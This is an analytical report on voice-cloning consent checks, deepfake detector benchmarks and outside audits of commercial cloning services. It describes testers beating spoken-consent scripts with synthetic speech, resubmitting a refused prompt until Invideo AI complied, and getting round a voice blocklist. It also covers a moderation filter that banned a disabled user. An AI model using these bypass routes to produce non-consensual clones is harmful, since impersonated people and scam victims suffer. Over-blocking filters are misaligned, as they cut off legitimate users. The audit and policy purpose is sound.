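The ASVspoof 5 recordings come from almost 2,000 people reading English audiobooks on their own equipment. Contributors cloned these voices with synthesis systems and could test their fakes against stand-in detectors while tuning them. The final test for stand-alone detectors had about 139,000 genuine clips and 542,000 fake ones, which were made with 16 kinds of attack that the 53 teams had not seen in training. Seven of the 16 were adversarial, meaning their makers had altered the audio specifically to mislead a detector, a speaker verifier or both.

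Two well-regarded older detectors did badly, with equal error rates of 29% and 36%. The best team restricted to the organisers' training data reached 8.61%. The best team in the open condition, which also allowed large speech models pre-trained on other data, reached 2.59%.

Wang and colleagues then tested four of the top five open-condition systems on 3,000 genuine and 3,000 fake clips from each of several other collections, including clips of celebrities and politicians from social media. The four systems had EERs between 3.3% and 4.3% on ASVspoof 5 itself. On the other collections, their EERs were between 6.9% and 26.6%, and all but one of the 20 results were above 10%. The researchers concluded that current detectors overfit to the traits of particular datasets.

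Hong and colleagues found an even larger drop in performance. Their best detector had an EER of 0.83% on fakes from the systems used in its training, but 24.84% on fakes from eight newer systems that were not in its training data. The second test had only 326 clips, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the drop is consistent with the ASVspoof results. They also note that new synthesis methods appear monthly, while retraining a detector can take months or years.

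A later competition, WildSpoof 2026, used messier recordings. It had one track for generating synthetic speech and another for verifying speakers when some of the speech is synthetic (Wu, Jung and colleagues, 2025, *WildSpoof Challenge Evaluation Plan*). According to *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026), the main data for the verification track contain 1,251 speakers, about 150,000 genuine clips with natural background noise, and about 2.4 million fakes from 23 synthesis systems. Farhadipour, Jin and colleagues (2026) entered a system, described in *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles*, that reached an EER of 0.16% for spoof detection on familiar data, and 2.08% for the combined task of verifying the speaker and checking that the speech is genuine. It too was weaker on unfamiliar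 datasets, including ASVspoof 5.

Training a detector on more synthesisers helps it recognise speech from those synthesisers. A vendor has an advantage with its own models because it can train a detector on unlimited output from them. An impostor who uses someone else's model is harder to detect.

Even a good detector can fail if its threshold is badly placed. The system with the 2.59% EER would have accepted every fake clip at the threshold that the ASVspoof organisers fixed in advance, $-\log 1.9$ (about $-0.64$), because its scores all lay between 0 and 1. The system ranked the clips very well, but its scores were on the wrong scale. Simple rescaling largely fixed this, so a vendor can easily correct the mistake if it tests its threshold on new data.

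The competition results also leave out recordings replayed through a loudspeaker, one of the two substitutes for a live speaker. Earlier ASVspoof competitions had a separate task for them, but ASVspoof 5 dropped it, and its speaker-verification track assumed that the fake speech entered the telephone line directly. A vendor therefore can't treat these error rates as those of a full liveness check.

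### The Hugging Face consent gate

Hugging Face published its design, mentioned earlier, in October 2025 as a "voice consent gate" with a working demonstration. In full, it goes as follows:

1. A language model writes a pair of sentences for this session, about 20 words in all. One states consent and names the cloning model. The other is about an everyday topic such as the weather, and supplies a wider range of vowels and consonants.
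2. The speaker reads both sentences aloud. Hugging Face recommends taking the audio straight from a microphone and not allowing uploads.
3. A speech recogniser transcribes the reading, and the software compares the transcript with the text.
4. If they match, the gate opens, and the cloning model takes the consent recording as its voice sample.
5. The user can then type any text and hear it in that voice.

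Requiring the speaker to record a consent statement ties the consent to the cloned voice. It also stops a well-meaning user who assumes a colleague won't mind, since the colleague has to be there to read the statement.

Measured against the five claims that valid consent involves, the gate covers rather little:

| Claim | What the gate tests |
|---|---|
| The voice belongs to an identified person | Nothing. It asks for no name and has no voiceprint to compare |
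| That person took part | In part. New sentences make old recordings useless, but synthetic speech could contain them |
| The person understood and agreed | The recording contains words of agreement. Understanding goes untested |
| The agreement covers this use | The sentence names the model, but the user can type anything afterwards |
| The speaker can withdraw | Nothing |

Hugging Face acknowledges the main weakness of its design, which it calls "not foolproof" because another text-to-speech system could produce the matching phrase. It suggests that later versions might compare speaker embeddings, check where the audio came from, or use data captured during the live recording. Comparing embeddings wouldn't help the basic version much, because it has only one recording. The service would need an earlier, trustworthy recording of the same person for comparison.

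The post also describes ways to adapt the code, one of which weakens the safeguard. A developer can clone the voice from other files that the speaker agrees to in the spoken statement, such as recordings already online. The statement and the sample are then separate again, and the published demonstration does not check that the voices match, so an impostor could consent in their own voice to the cloning of somebody else's. A developer who wants this option needs speaker verification, which the basic version does not require.

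### Less predictable prompts

Vendors can strengthen the prompt. Alania-2 draws its sentence from about three million combinations, and the sentence expires after 15 minutes, so an impostor is very unlikely to have a recording of the right words.

A shorter deadline, such as the ten seconds of ElevenLabs' captcha, works against a person searching through old recordings but does little against software. Alania-2 starts speaking in a cloned voice about a tenth of a second after a request. Slow readers, people who stammer, and anyone reading in a second language struggle with ten seconds. Fifteen minutes with a random sentence is probably the better choice.

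### Identity documents

An identity document gives the vendor the user's name, which no audio test can do. It also makes a false statement riskier for the user, because the vendor knows whom to report. But a passport contains a photograph and no voice recording. If a user uploads their own genuine passport with somebody else's voice samples, the passport proves who the user is but not whose voice is in the samples. To link the passport to the voice, the vendor has to watch the person in the photograph read the prompt, by video or in person.

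Using video adds face recognition, which has its own errors. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, objects to remote facial recognition in its *APA Comments* on NIST's draft identity guidelines, partly because the technology has produced biased results. EPIC also expects face and voice biometrics to become weaker proof of identity as AI makes them easier to fake. It prefers checks that run on the person's own device, or live or in-person help from a human.

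On-device checking would keep the speaker's voiceprint from the vendor. But the vendor would then have to trust a result from a phone controlled by the user, who is the person under suspicion. A live video call with a trained employee avoids that problem but costs far more than an instant clone sells for.

### Telling the speaker

A service could also contact the speaker and wait for an answer before it releases the clone. This is the only design here that gives an absent speaker a chance to object. It could also make withdrawal practical. As of October 2026, HeyGen lets people whose voices it has cloned ask for removal at any time, but this helps only people who know a clone exists. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), a study of familiar voices in social robots, calls for more continuous consent that speakers could track, update and retract.

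The hard part is finding the right person to notify. The service has to get the email address from a source other than the user, because an impostor could supply one of their own, as with the name-and-email form that Speechify abandoned.

A vendor might instead search a register of enrolled voices for the owner. Such a search makes far more errors than a comparison of two recordings, because each additional person in the register is another chance of a false match. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* tested this with 60 voices that software had generated from written descriptions, so no real person was the target. At the threshold where false matches and missed matches were equally frequent, one network matched 12% of these voices to a professional voice actor in the gallery of enrolled voices, and another matched 17%. A notification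 system built this way would send a fair number of alarming messages to people whose voices nobody had used. It would also need a large store of voiceprints, and could warn only people who had agreed to be in it.

For most private individuals, notice works only if the vendor already has a reliable way to reach them. An employer cloning its own staff's voices could notify them, but a recording of a stranger's voicemail greeting doesn't give the vendor a verified address for sending notice.

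### What the checks cost honest users

Every added test rejects some genuine speakers. A detector that wrongly rejects 10% of genuine readings and misses 10% of synthetic ones would roughly match the better ASVspoof finalists on unfamiliar data. If 5% of readings are synthetic, as the organisers assumed, the detector would catch 45 of the 50 synthetic readings in every 1,000. It would also reject 95 of the 950 genuine ones, so about two thirds of the readings it rejected would be genuine.

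Ordinary recording conditions can make this worse. When Hong and colleagues added noise 10 decibels below the level of the speech, their detector's EER rose from 0.83% to 16.24%. Training with noisy examples brought it down to 2.55%, so vendors can deal with much of this problem. Wang and colleagues warn that software that cleans up or compresses speech with neural networks can leave traces in genuine speech that resemble those of a fake. A detector could therefore classify someone's real voice as synthetic just because their headset uses AI noise reduction.

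Keeping consent recordings as evidence also creates a privacy risk. A consent recording is a clean sample of the speaker's voice, and Hugging Face's design depends on such a recording being enough to make a clone. A vendor that keeps thousands of them as proof therefore holds thousands of samples ready for cloning, with names attached if it also checks documents. PatientDesk AI asks for separate consent to the biometric comparison, never stores the embeddings, and deletes uploaded recordings seven days after training. Keeping less data limits the damage from a leak, but leaves less to examine if a speaker complains a year later. Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants in *Seeing the Voice, Preserving the Self* (2026), a design study for text-to-speech, also worried about how services would save, access and use their cloned voices. They wanted explicit consent and somebody to hold accountable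 for misuse.

People with impaired speech can fail all three tests. A recogniser trained mostly on typical speech may mistranscribe their reading of the prompt. Speaker verification may fail because illness has changed the person's voice since they made the old recordings they want to clone. A spoof detector is meant to detect synthetic speech, so it should reject anyone who speaks through a synthetic voice. *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* proposes treating speech that doesn't match a person's enrolled voice as synthetic, and explicitly leaves out people who rely on assistive speech.

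Allowing extra attempts doesn't solve the problem of false rejections. A false rejection rate of 1% could mean that every speaker fails one time in a hundred, in which case a second try nearly always works, or that one speaker in a hundred fails every time. A vendor can tell which is true only by testing many people, including people with speech impairments, several times each. Alania-2's published figures come from 13 people.

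## What happened when outsiders tested the checks?

Between May 2024 and July 2026, four outside groups tried to clone people's voices on commercial services, much as an impostor would. All four got past the consent checks on most of the products they tried. They mostly tested cheap and free products, though, where the checks are weakest. None tested the voice captcha on ElevenLabs' professional clones, or the spoken statements that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Murf require.

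### Eight politicians, May 2024

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that campaigns against online hate and disinformation, ran the first and largest test. It picked the six publicly available voice cloning tools with the most web traffic: ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Descript, Veed and Invideo AI, which makes whole videos from a typed prompt.

The researchers cut about two minutes of speech from one public video of each of eight politicians. They tried to generate five false statements in each politician's voice, such as an admission of misusing campaign funds or a warning not to vote because of bomb threats at polling stations. This made 40 tests per tool and 240 in all. A test counted as a "safety failure" if the voice was recognisable and at least two researchers agreed that the clip could mislead people.

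| Tool | Spoken statement required | Convincing clip | Blocked | Unconvincing clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speechify | No | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| PlayHT | No | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Invideo AI | Yes | 38 | 0 | 2 |
| Descript | Yes | 34 | 0 | 6 |
| Veed | Yes | 27 | 0 | 13 |
| ElevenLabs | No | 14 | 25 | 1 |
| All six | | 193 | 25 | 22 |

The safeguards failed in 193 of 240 tests (80%) across six products. If anything, this understates how often they failed, because a test counted in the company's favor whenever its clone sounded bad. Only ElevenLabs blocked any requests, and 215 of the 240 (90%) produced audio.

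Descript, Invideo AI and Veed each required a specific spoken statement before they would clone a voice. The researchers had no recordings of the politicians reading these statements, so they made them with another cloning tool. The three services blocked none of the 120 tests, and 99 of the tests produced a convincing clip.

Michigan Public (2024) pointed out that the requirement did keep out public recordings. The same three products would presumably have blocked all 120 attempts by someone who only knew how to upload a clip from the internet, but the test assumed a user who was willing to use a second tool.

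The 25 clips ElevenLabs blocked were five statements each in the voices of Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer. The blocks came from the company's blocklist of people whose voices its system refuses to clone. A month later, ElevenLabs told Proof News that the list covered only candidates in US presidential and UK prime ministerial elections. Consistent with that, Emmanuel Macron, Ursula von der Leyen and Thierry Breton had no such protection, and 14 of their 15 clips were convincing. No consent check at any of the six companies stopped a clip.

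Written rules made no visible difference either. In May 2024, Speechify's terms banned deceptive clones made without the speaker's explicit consent, while PlayHT's had no explicit ban on non-consensual cloning, misleading content or election content. Both products made convincing clips 40 times out of 40.

The zero for Invideo AI doesn't reflect some initial refusals. The service first refused to generate the bomb-threat statement for two of the politicians, because it "promotes fear and potential misinformation", but generated the audio when the researchers entered the same prompt again. The Center for Countering Digital Hate scored the final outcome, which is a fair measure of what a persistent user can get, though a prankster who gives up easily might have stopped at the refusal.

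The researchers judged the clips themselves, knowing they were fake, and their organisation was campaigning for binding rules on AI companies. Independent listeners might have been harder or easier to fool. The published report contains no replies from the six vendors.

A bigger problem for anyone interested in consent is that each product's 40 tests amount to only eight tests of its consent check, one per politician. The check runs when the user makes a clone, so making five clips with one clone of Macron's voice tests it only once.

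### Eight tools, June 2024

Proof News acted as an average user trying to clone an identifiable person's voice and noted any obstacles. Its reporters tried seven self-service tools and looked at Respeecher's application process. The seven were LOVO, VoCloner and every product from the May test except Invideo AI.

The reporters met few obstacles, as most of the tools required only an account, a sample and a ticked box. VoCloner's terms did not mention consent and specified only "noncommercial use". At Descript and Veed, the reporters got past the consent scripts with synthetic speech, which they found especially easy to make on PlayHT's free version. Two groups had now beaten the same kind of check in the same way within about a month, so the first result was not a one-off.

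Proof News did not score how convincing the clones were or count attempts, so its investigation produced a list of obstacles but no success rate. Proof News also acknowledged that it had not covered every tool or every way of misusing one.

LOVO, Descript, PlayHT and Coqui (the company behind VoCloner) did not respond to requests for comment. ElevenLabs pointed to the captcha on its professional version. According to Proof News, that version cost $99 a month, compared with $5 for the plan the reporters had used.

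### Is cloning a cloned voice "an unrealistic use case"?

Veed's co-founder, Sabba Keynejad, called the test "an unrealistic use case." Keynejad argued that anyone who can answer Veed's script in a synthetic version of someone's voice must already have a clone of that voice, and so has no reason to clone it again on a second service that requires registration. Keynejad suggested that the other tools should improve their security.

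The May figures give this argument some support. Veed produced 13 unconvincing clips out of 40, the most of any tool, while Speechify and PlayHT, which accepted the public recordings directly, produced none. Cloning a clone may well lose some of the likeness, so someone who wanted a fake voicemail from Macron had good reason to use the first clone instead of putting it through a second tool.

The argument is weaker if the second tool can do something the first can't. In June 2024, Speechify's free accounts generated at most 1,000 characters at a time and PlayHT deleted each free clone after an hour, but these limits were only a nuisance. Video is a better reason to switch, because a service that only produces speech can't make it. Veed offers AI avatars, and Invideo AI turned a single sentence from the May researchers into a minute-long video in which a cloned Biden urged people to stay away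 from the polls. Services also differ in which scripts they block, so a user might move a voice to a more permissive service.

Veed's conduct is also hard to reconcile with its reply. In the same statement, the company said it had "recently added enhanced measures" that automatically blocked the voices of well-known politicians and celebrities. But Veed already required users to read out a script, and no public recording exists of a president reading it. Unless a very good impressionist read the script, a president's voice could reach Veed's cloning system without the president only if somebody faked the reading. The new blocklist was therefore useful mainly in the situation that Keynejad had called unrealistic.

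Keynejad was probably right that Veed gave impostors little extra ability to do harm while easier tools were readily available. But making that argument means conceding that Veed's check can't tell a consenting speaker from a synthesiser. The argument also holds only while Veed's competitors have weaker checks.

### One employee's voice, March 2025

Consumer Reports tested five companies from the 2024 tests (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, LOVO and Descript), plus Resemble AI. It chose free or cheap products with varying safeguards. On each one, researchers tried to clone the voice of a Consumer Reports employee from publicly available audio. A blocklist of public figures would not protect an ordinary employee. This test is closer than the politicians' test to the fraud that most people have reason to fear, in which a caller imitates a relative or a boss.

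*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, the organisation's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, reports that the researchers easily made a clone on four of the six products (Brookman, 2025). These were the four that asked only for self-attestation: ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and LOVO.

Descript required the user to record a consent statement. Consumer Reports noted that someone could easily get round this with a statement generated by another tool, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Both 2024 tests had exploited this weakness, and Descript evidently still had it nine months later.

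Resemble AI required users to record live audio for their first clone rather than upload a file. The researchers got past this by playing a recording of the employee, but IT Brew reported that the result was not a "compelling" impersonation. Recording a loudspeaker through a microphone usually loses some detail, which may explain the poor likeness. If so, the product was protected by the loss in sound quality rather than by its live audio check, which had accepted the recording.

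The accounts of Resemble AI's check are not quite consistent. Brookman told the senators that both Descript and Resemble AI required a specific phrase. But an ordinary recording of the employee would not have contained Resemble AI's phrase, so Resemble AI should have rejected it if it enforced the wording. Either Resemble AI didn't check the words, or Brookman simplified two different procedures into one.

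News reports also differed on how many products failed. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) counted four of six, while NBC Miami reported that five had safeguards that were easy to bypass and that only Descript's was "somewhat effective". The difference is Resemble AI. Its check failed, which brings the number of failed checks to five, but only the other four products gave an impostor a usable clone with no effort.

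The companies with better consent checks didn't always collect more information about their users. Speechify, LOVO, PlayHT and Descript let people open an account with just a name, an email address or both. ElevenLabs and Resemble AI charged $5 and $1 respectively for cloning, so they at least had a payment to trace. Descript had the most effective consent check of the six but one of the weakest identity checks, while ElevenLabs had a weak consent check but one of the stronger identity checks.

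Consumer Reports had questioned the companies in November 2024, and several defended their practices, according to Claburn, a reporter for The Register. Speechify did not answer, according to the later complaint about the company. Resemble AI told NBC News that it had "implemented robust safeguards", which is hard to reconcile with a live-audio check that accepted a recording.

In a more detailed reply, summarised by Biometric Update, ElevenLabs listed four safeguards: customer screening, the voice captcha, a blocklist that by then covered hundreds of public figures, and signed metadata that it was adding to its audio to show where a file came from. None of these would have prevented the researchers' clone. The researchers passed the customer screening, whatever it involved. The captcha applied only to professional clones, the employee was not a public figure, and metadata labels a file that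 already exists.

The test used only one employee's voice, so it was even smaller than the Center's. The organisation also chose its six products to show a range of practices, so the "four of six" result can't be generalised to two thirds of the market.

Brookman's recommendations included a mechanism to confirm the speaker's consent, such as a unique script for the user to record. By then, two groups had already passed script checks using synthetic speech. The advice is still reasonable for the four companies that had only a tick box, but companies that already had a script needed something more.

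### Speechify's script, July 2026

The most recent test covered only Speechify. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which students at UCLA's law school prepared, asks US state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission to act against the company. The testers opened free and paid accounts on Speechify's ordinary reading product and on Speechify Studio, its product for people who make voiceovers. They cloned the voice of a private person and the voice of a public figure who had not licensed it.

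By then, Speechify Studio displayed a script for the speaker to read aloud, but the testers found that the company did not enforce it. When they played an old recording with different words, Studio accepted it "without objection". Users could also skip the reading and upload an audio file. They then only had to tick a box and type a name, which Speechify did not verify.

The box included an assurance that the voice did not belong to a celebrity or politician, but the testers cloned Biden's voice from a speech. They had the clone repeat the message of a January 2024 robocall in which a fake Biden told New Hampshire voters to skip the primary. Speechify's voices also read out all four scam scripts printed in the complaint, including one with a grandchild begging for bail money and one with a boss asking for gift cards.

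The complaint describes the script as a fake safeguard, designed to look protective, that deceives customers. But Speechify may have meant it only as a recording aid, since a cloning system needs a sample with a good variety of speech sounds and a script gives the user something suitable to say. In that case, the testers thought they had found a broken safeguard when the safeguard was actually missing, though either way the script doesn't protect the person whose voice is cloned.

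The Consumer Federation of America wrote its complaint about Speechify to persuade regulators, and the evidence deserves more caution than the complaint's confident tone suggests. The federation's one-page summary, *Speechify's Unfair and Deceptive Practices* (2026), calls cloning a voice for a scam "shockingly easy". The complaint's methodology gives no count of attempts, so readers can't tell whether Speechify ever refused one.

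Some of the complaint's arguments also go further than its evidence. It reports that cloning on Studio required a paid plan, starting at $19 a month and billed as a full year, or $228 up front. A payment normally leaves some trail, which weakens the complaint's warning that people can clone voices under invented identities without leaving any digital trail. The testers also found that a voice cloned on Studio worked in Speechify's free reading product. The complaint presents this as a way round the paywall, although somebody still had to pay to make the clone.

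The central finding doesn't depend on any of this. The testers described a specific failure that anyone with a Studio account could have checked at the time. One accepted recording that didn't match the script is enough to show that Speechify wasn't reliably enforcing it.

### Did any vendor improve between tests?

The tests are hard to compare directly because each group used different voices and sometimes different plans. But several products appeared in more than one test, and their consent checks changed less than one might expect from the companies' announcements.

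PlayHT and LOVO relied on the same tick box in June 2024 and March 2025. Descript required a spoken script in all three tests that included the service, and synthetic speech could defeat that check each time.

ElevenLabs expanded its blocklist from election candidates in two countries to what it says are hundreds of public figures, which improved protection for the people on the list. A private person's only protection was the tick box, in both June 2024 and March 2025. None of the testers reported the verification step that the company now requires for some flagged voices.

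Veed blocked none of the eight politicians in the May 2024 test. It announced its blocklist a few weeks afterward, but none of the later tests included Veed, so the announcement is unverified.

Speechify changed the most. In 2024 and early 2025, anybody could clone a voice there for free after ticking a box. By July 2026, cloning on Studio cost money and came with a script, but the script did nothing to establish consent. In September 2026, after all four tests, Speechify introduced a single-use phrase for developers. As described, it is far stricter than anything the four groups tested, but the complaint was about Studio, not the developer interface.

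Several vendors have reported improvements, but none of the four tests found a vendor's consent check working better than it had in an earlier test. Consumer Reports' comparison from March 2025 appears to be the latest to cover several companies. Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, still relied on that test and the one by Proof News when she wrote to voice cloning companies in April 2026. Both tests predate most of the stricter checks that vendors now describe.

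### What a small test can show

One successful clone is enough to prove that a check can fail, so the small samples don't undermine the failures that testers found. Sample size matters more when testers find no failures, for example if someone can't get past a new check in eight tries and concludes that it works.

Suppose that each attempt to get past a check succeeds with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

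$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Any success rate below this bound is reasonably compatible with the result. The table's last column shows what the bound would mean for a user who makes ten attempts.

| Attempts, none successful | Upper bound on the true success rate | Chance of at least one success in ten tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 8 | 31% | 98% |
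| 40 | 7% | 53% |
| 299 | 1% | 10% |

Testers made 40 attempts on each product in May 2024. Even if a check had blocked all 40, a determined user could still beat it about half the time. Ruling out a success rate above 1% takes 299 attempts with no successes.

These figures assume independent attempts, and repeated attempts with the same voice usually aren't. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

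$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of attempts per voice, and $\rho$ measures how strongly the outcomes for one voice are correlated, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). ElevenLabs blocked either all five of a politician's clips or none of them, so for its blocklist $\rho$ was 1. With $m = 5$, the 40 tests are equivalent to 8 independent ones. If a product had blocked everything in a test like this, the correct upper bound would have been 31%, rather than the 7% that 40 independent tests would give.

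ElevenLabs' block rate of 25 in 40 does not apply to other voices, because it depends on how many of the chosen politicians were standing in American or British elections. If the test had used eight continental European politicians, the same software would probably have blocked nothing.

Small tests are also poor at detecting improvement. Suppose testers clone all eight of their chosen voices one year and only four out of eight the next. If the check hadn't changed, a gap at least that large in either direction would turn up about 8% of the time by Fisher's exact test, a standard way of comparing two small groups. Most researchers would want that figure below 5% before crediting the vendor with an improvement.

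None of the four groups measured how often the checks rejected honest users, so a service that refused everybody would have passed all four tests. A useful audit would also include speakers who do consent, and would report how often they were rejected as well as how often impostors succeeded.

Vendors could produce much better figures than outsiders can, because they see every attempt on their own systems. Senator Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and Veed, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026). In the letter to ElevenLabs, which the Joint Economic Committee (2026) published, she asked how many attempts at non-consensual cloning the company has detected and how many of those it caught before the user had a clone. She also asked for the blocklist's success rate as a percentage.

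Even if a company answered fully, it could count only the attempts it notices. If a user ticks the box falsely and clones a neighbour's voice, the clone looks ordinary in the company's logs. A vendor that caught 90% of the attempts it knew about might therefore still be missing most attempts. Planted attempts avoid this problem because the testers know in advance that the speaker has not consented to the vendor's terms. An outside group paying for accounts would struggle to make 299 planted attempts, but a vendor testing its own product could do it cheaply.

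## What stops misuse after the consent check?

A service that relies on a tick box for consent can still refuse certain voices and scripts, identify its customers, monitor how they use their accounts, and keep records that trace a clip to the account that made it. Refusing a voice or script can stop a fake before anyone hears it. The other measures mostly help to find the maker afterwards, although fear of getting caught may deter some people. None of these safeguards depends on the speaker's consent, so they also apply to a user who cloned a voice with permission and then misused it.

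### Blocklists of voices

A blocklist takes effect when the user uploads a sample. ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026) describes screening samples against "no-go voices", a list of people the company considers too risky to clone, using a method it calls proprietary. Such a system would normally compute an embedding of the new sample, compare it with a stored voiceprint for each person on the list, and refuse to make the clone if any voiceprint is close enough.

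As with a register of enrolled voices, every added name is another chance of a false match. If an innocent sample matches any one listed person with probability $f$, the chance that it matches at least one of $N$ people is about

$$1-(1-f)^N$$

With 500 names and an $f$ of 0.01%, this comes to 4.9%, so the vendor would wrongly reject about one innocent upload in 20. The vendor can demand a closer match, but then more poor recordings of listed people get through. This tradeoff is one reason not to put everybody on the list, and a simpler one is that the vendor has no voiceprint for most people.

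ElevenLabs introduced the list in February 2024, according to GZERO Media's *Hello, yes, this is Scott's AI voice speaking*, a few weeks after somebody used its software to make the fake Biden robocall. The company has since described the list's coverage in election announcements, including ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections* (2024), and on a help page, ElevenLabs' *What are No-Go Voices?*

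| Date | Whose voices the list covered, by the company's description |
|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Candidates in presidential or prime ministerial elections, starting with the US and UK |
| Autumn 2024 | "Hundreds" of candidates, elected officials, other political figures and celebrities |
| April 2026 (help page) | Political figures, including those in US and UK elections |
| August 2026 (help page) | Prominent public figures |
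| 2026, before Brazil's October elections | Public officials, candidates, celebrities and other widely recognised people |

The list has clearly grown, but the help page doesn't reliably show when. Its April 2026 wording was narrower than what ElevenLabs had announced 18 months earlier, so the new wording that appeared by August was probably an overdue update to the page. The company says it adds names in response to news, user reports and new elections.

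None of these descriptions includes a success rate, and the outside evidence is mixed. In tests for *Attack of the Voice Clones* (Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2024), the list stopped every clip of the five American and British politicians. But the same year, a 404 Media reporter found a way around the new block for Biden and for celebrities such as Taylor Swift (*ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed*). The two results are compatible if the first testers simply uploaded recordings while the reporter looked for a weakness, in which case the list would stop casual users but not determined ones.

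A blocklist also blocks a voice regardless of what the user plans to do with it. In January 2024, ElevenLabs still allowed clones of politicians for obvious parody. By that autumn, its rules prohibited any mimicking of candidates and elected officials. An upload filter couldn't have enforced the earlier rule, because nobody can tell whether a clip is satire before the user has written it. A match also doesn't show whether the person agreed to be cloned. ElevenLabs presumably has some way to make exceptions, because it has helped recreate the voices of lawmakers who lost the ability to speak.

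Aleksandra Pedraszewska, the company's head of AI safety, hoped other platforms would introduce similar lists "without delay", according to Global News' *Convincing AI deepfakes of politicians are getting easier, report warns* (2024). Veed announced one a few weeks later, as described earlier. WellSaid Labs, another speech vendor, responded to the 2024 elections by banning election misuse in its terms of service, but the ban doesn't technically block any voice. LOVO's position is less clear. In letters that the Joint Economic Committee published in April 2026, Senator Hassan asked ElevenLabs about its "no-go voices" by name, but had to ask LOVO whether it took any specific steps to protect public figures.

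### Screening the script

The first barrier that might help a private person is a text filter, which classifies what the user has typed and refuses to voice it if it looks like a scam or a threat. As of 2026, ElevenLabs used automated systems to block some content before creating it and to classify other content afterwards for staff to review. In 2024, it added a classifier for political content. A text filter works the same way for every voice, so unlike a consent check, it could stop a swatting call that uses a synthetic voice not cloned from a real person.

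A harmful script and a harmless one can be identical. A fraudster posing as someone's grandson might say he has crashed a car and needs bail money. A character in a radio play or an actor in a bank's course on spotting fraud might say the same words. The harm depends on who will hear the clip and what they will believe about it, but the vendor has only the text. A filter strict enough to stop the fraudster would also stop the play. Many deceptions also need only an ordinary request to call back.

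Some products take speech as input instead of a script. ElevenLabs' voice changer returns recorded speech in another voice, so the vendor would have to transcribe the recording before screening the words. Live conversation is even harder to screen, because the vendor has to act before the speaker finishes the sentence.

Little public evidence shows how often these filters stop real scams. Speechify's voices read out all four scam scripts in the July 2026 test. Hassan asked the companies whether they block phrases common in scams, and how often they check that the blocking works.

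Safeguards can also block legitimate users, which is a nuisance for most customers but serious for someone who needs a clone to speak. Joyce Esser, who has motor neuron disease, speaks by typing into a device that uses an ElevenLabs clone of her old voice, according to the MIT Technology Review article excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Woman Made Her AI Voice Clone Say 'Arse.'* (2025). Vice's *Disabled Woman’s AI Voice Clone Was Banned* reports that the company warned her about sentences such as "Come on, Hunnie, get your arse in gear!!" A representative told Esser that the company would dismiss the warning, but it banned her the next day, and she lost her voice again. The company later restored her account, but she never learned the reason for the ban, so the filter may not have been the direct cause.

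Human reviewers can correct some of this, but they can't listen to everything. In January 2024, five of ElevenLabs' 40 employees worked on moderation, while customers had generated more than 100 years of audio, or about 876,000 hours, in the previous 12 months (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024, *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs...*). Five people listening full time could have heard roughly 1% of it. In August 2025, ElevenLabs described its moderation team as growing, but at anything like that volume, staff depend on software to choose what they review. If the software misses a clip, they will probably never hear it unless somebody complains.

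### Identity and payment checks

Since at least 2024, ElevenLabs has required contact and payment details from everyone who uses its cloning tools. It uses these details to reject accounts linked to fraud or to places it considers high-risk. According to its *Privacy Policy* as of 24 November 2026, the company also collects IP addresses and device identifiers. It may ask for an identity document where the law allows or requires it, so an ordinary customer won't necessarily have to show one.

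A payment card identifies a user only if it is their own. Fraudsters are the customers most likely to pay with someone else's card, which leads investigators to another victim. Even when the card belongs to the user, a separate payment processor holds the details, so an investigator may have to approach two companies.

Price does little to keep impostors out. Biometric Update called $5 "not much of a barrier", and 404 Media found an introductory price of $1 a month in 2024. A successful scam can earn far more than that. A fee probably deters pranksters more than criminals, and pranksters are more likely to pay with a card in their own name.

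Another gap arises when a business builds cloning into its own product. ElevenLabs' privacy policy doesn't cover people who use its services this way, because a contract with the business governs their data instead. The vendor may know only which business sent a request, and has to rely on that business to know who its users are.

### Monitoring and bans

A vendor that monitors accounts can distinguish a user who tries once to upload a president's voice, perhaps as a joke, from one who tries ten times in an hour and probably isn't joking. ElevenLabs acts against users who try to generate blocked voices. Under its *Prohibited Use Policy*, as of October 2026, an attempted violation counts as a violation.

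A vendor can make an imperfect check much more useful by acting on failed attempts. In the earlier illustration, a check that blocked 93% of single attempts failed about half the time against somebody who tried ten times. If the vendor suspends the account after three failed attempts, the chance of getting through falls to about 20%. But suspension only works if the attacker can't open another account.

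ElevenLabs also receives tips from outside investigators and the public, and has a separate form for people who believe someone has used their voice without consent. Like HeyGen's removal requests, the form helps only speakers who already know about the clone.

The penalties range from a warning to a permanent ban and a report to the police. ElevenLabs seems to have softened its position on bans. In August 2025, it said it permanently banned users who violated its policies. By November 2026, it reserved bans for "persistent or serious violators", according to its *Safety* page, where it also acknowledged that safeguards sometimes block good customers and miss bad ones. Users can appeal. Under its *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* procedures, ElevenLabs gives anyone whose account it restricts the reason and a way to complain.

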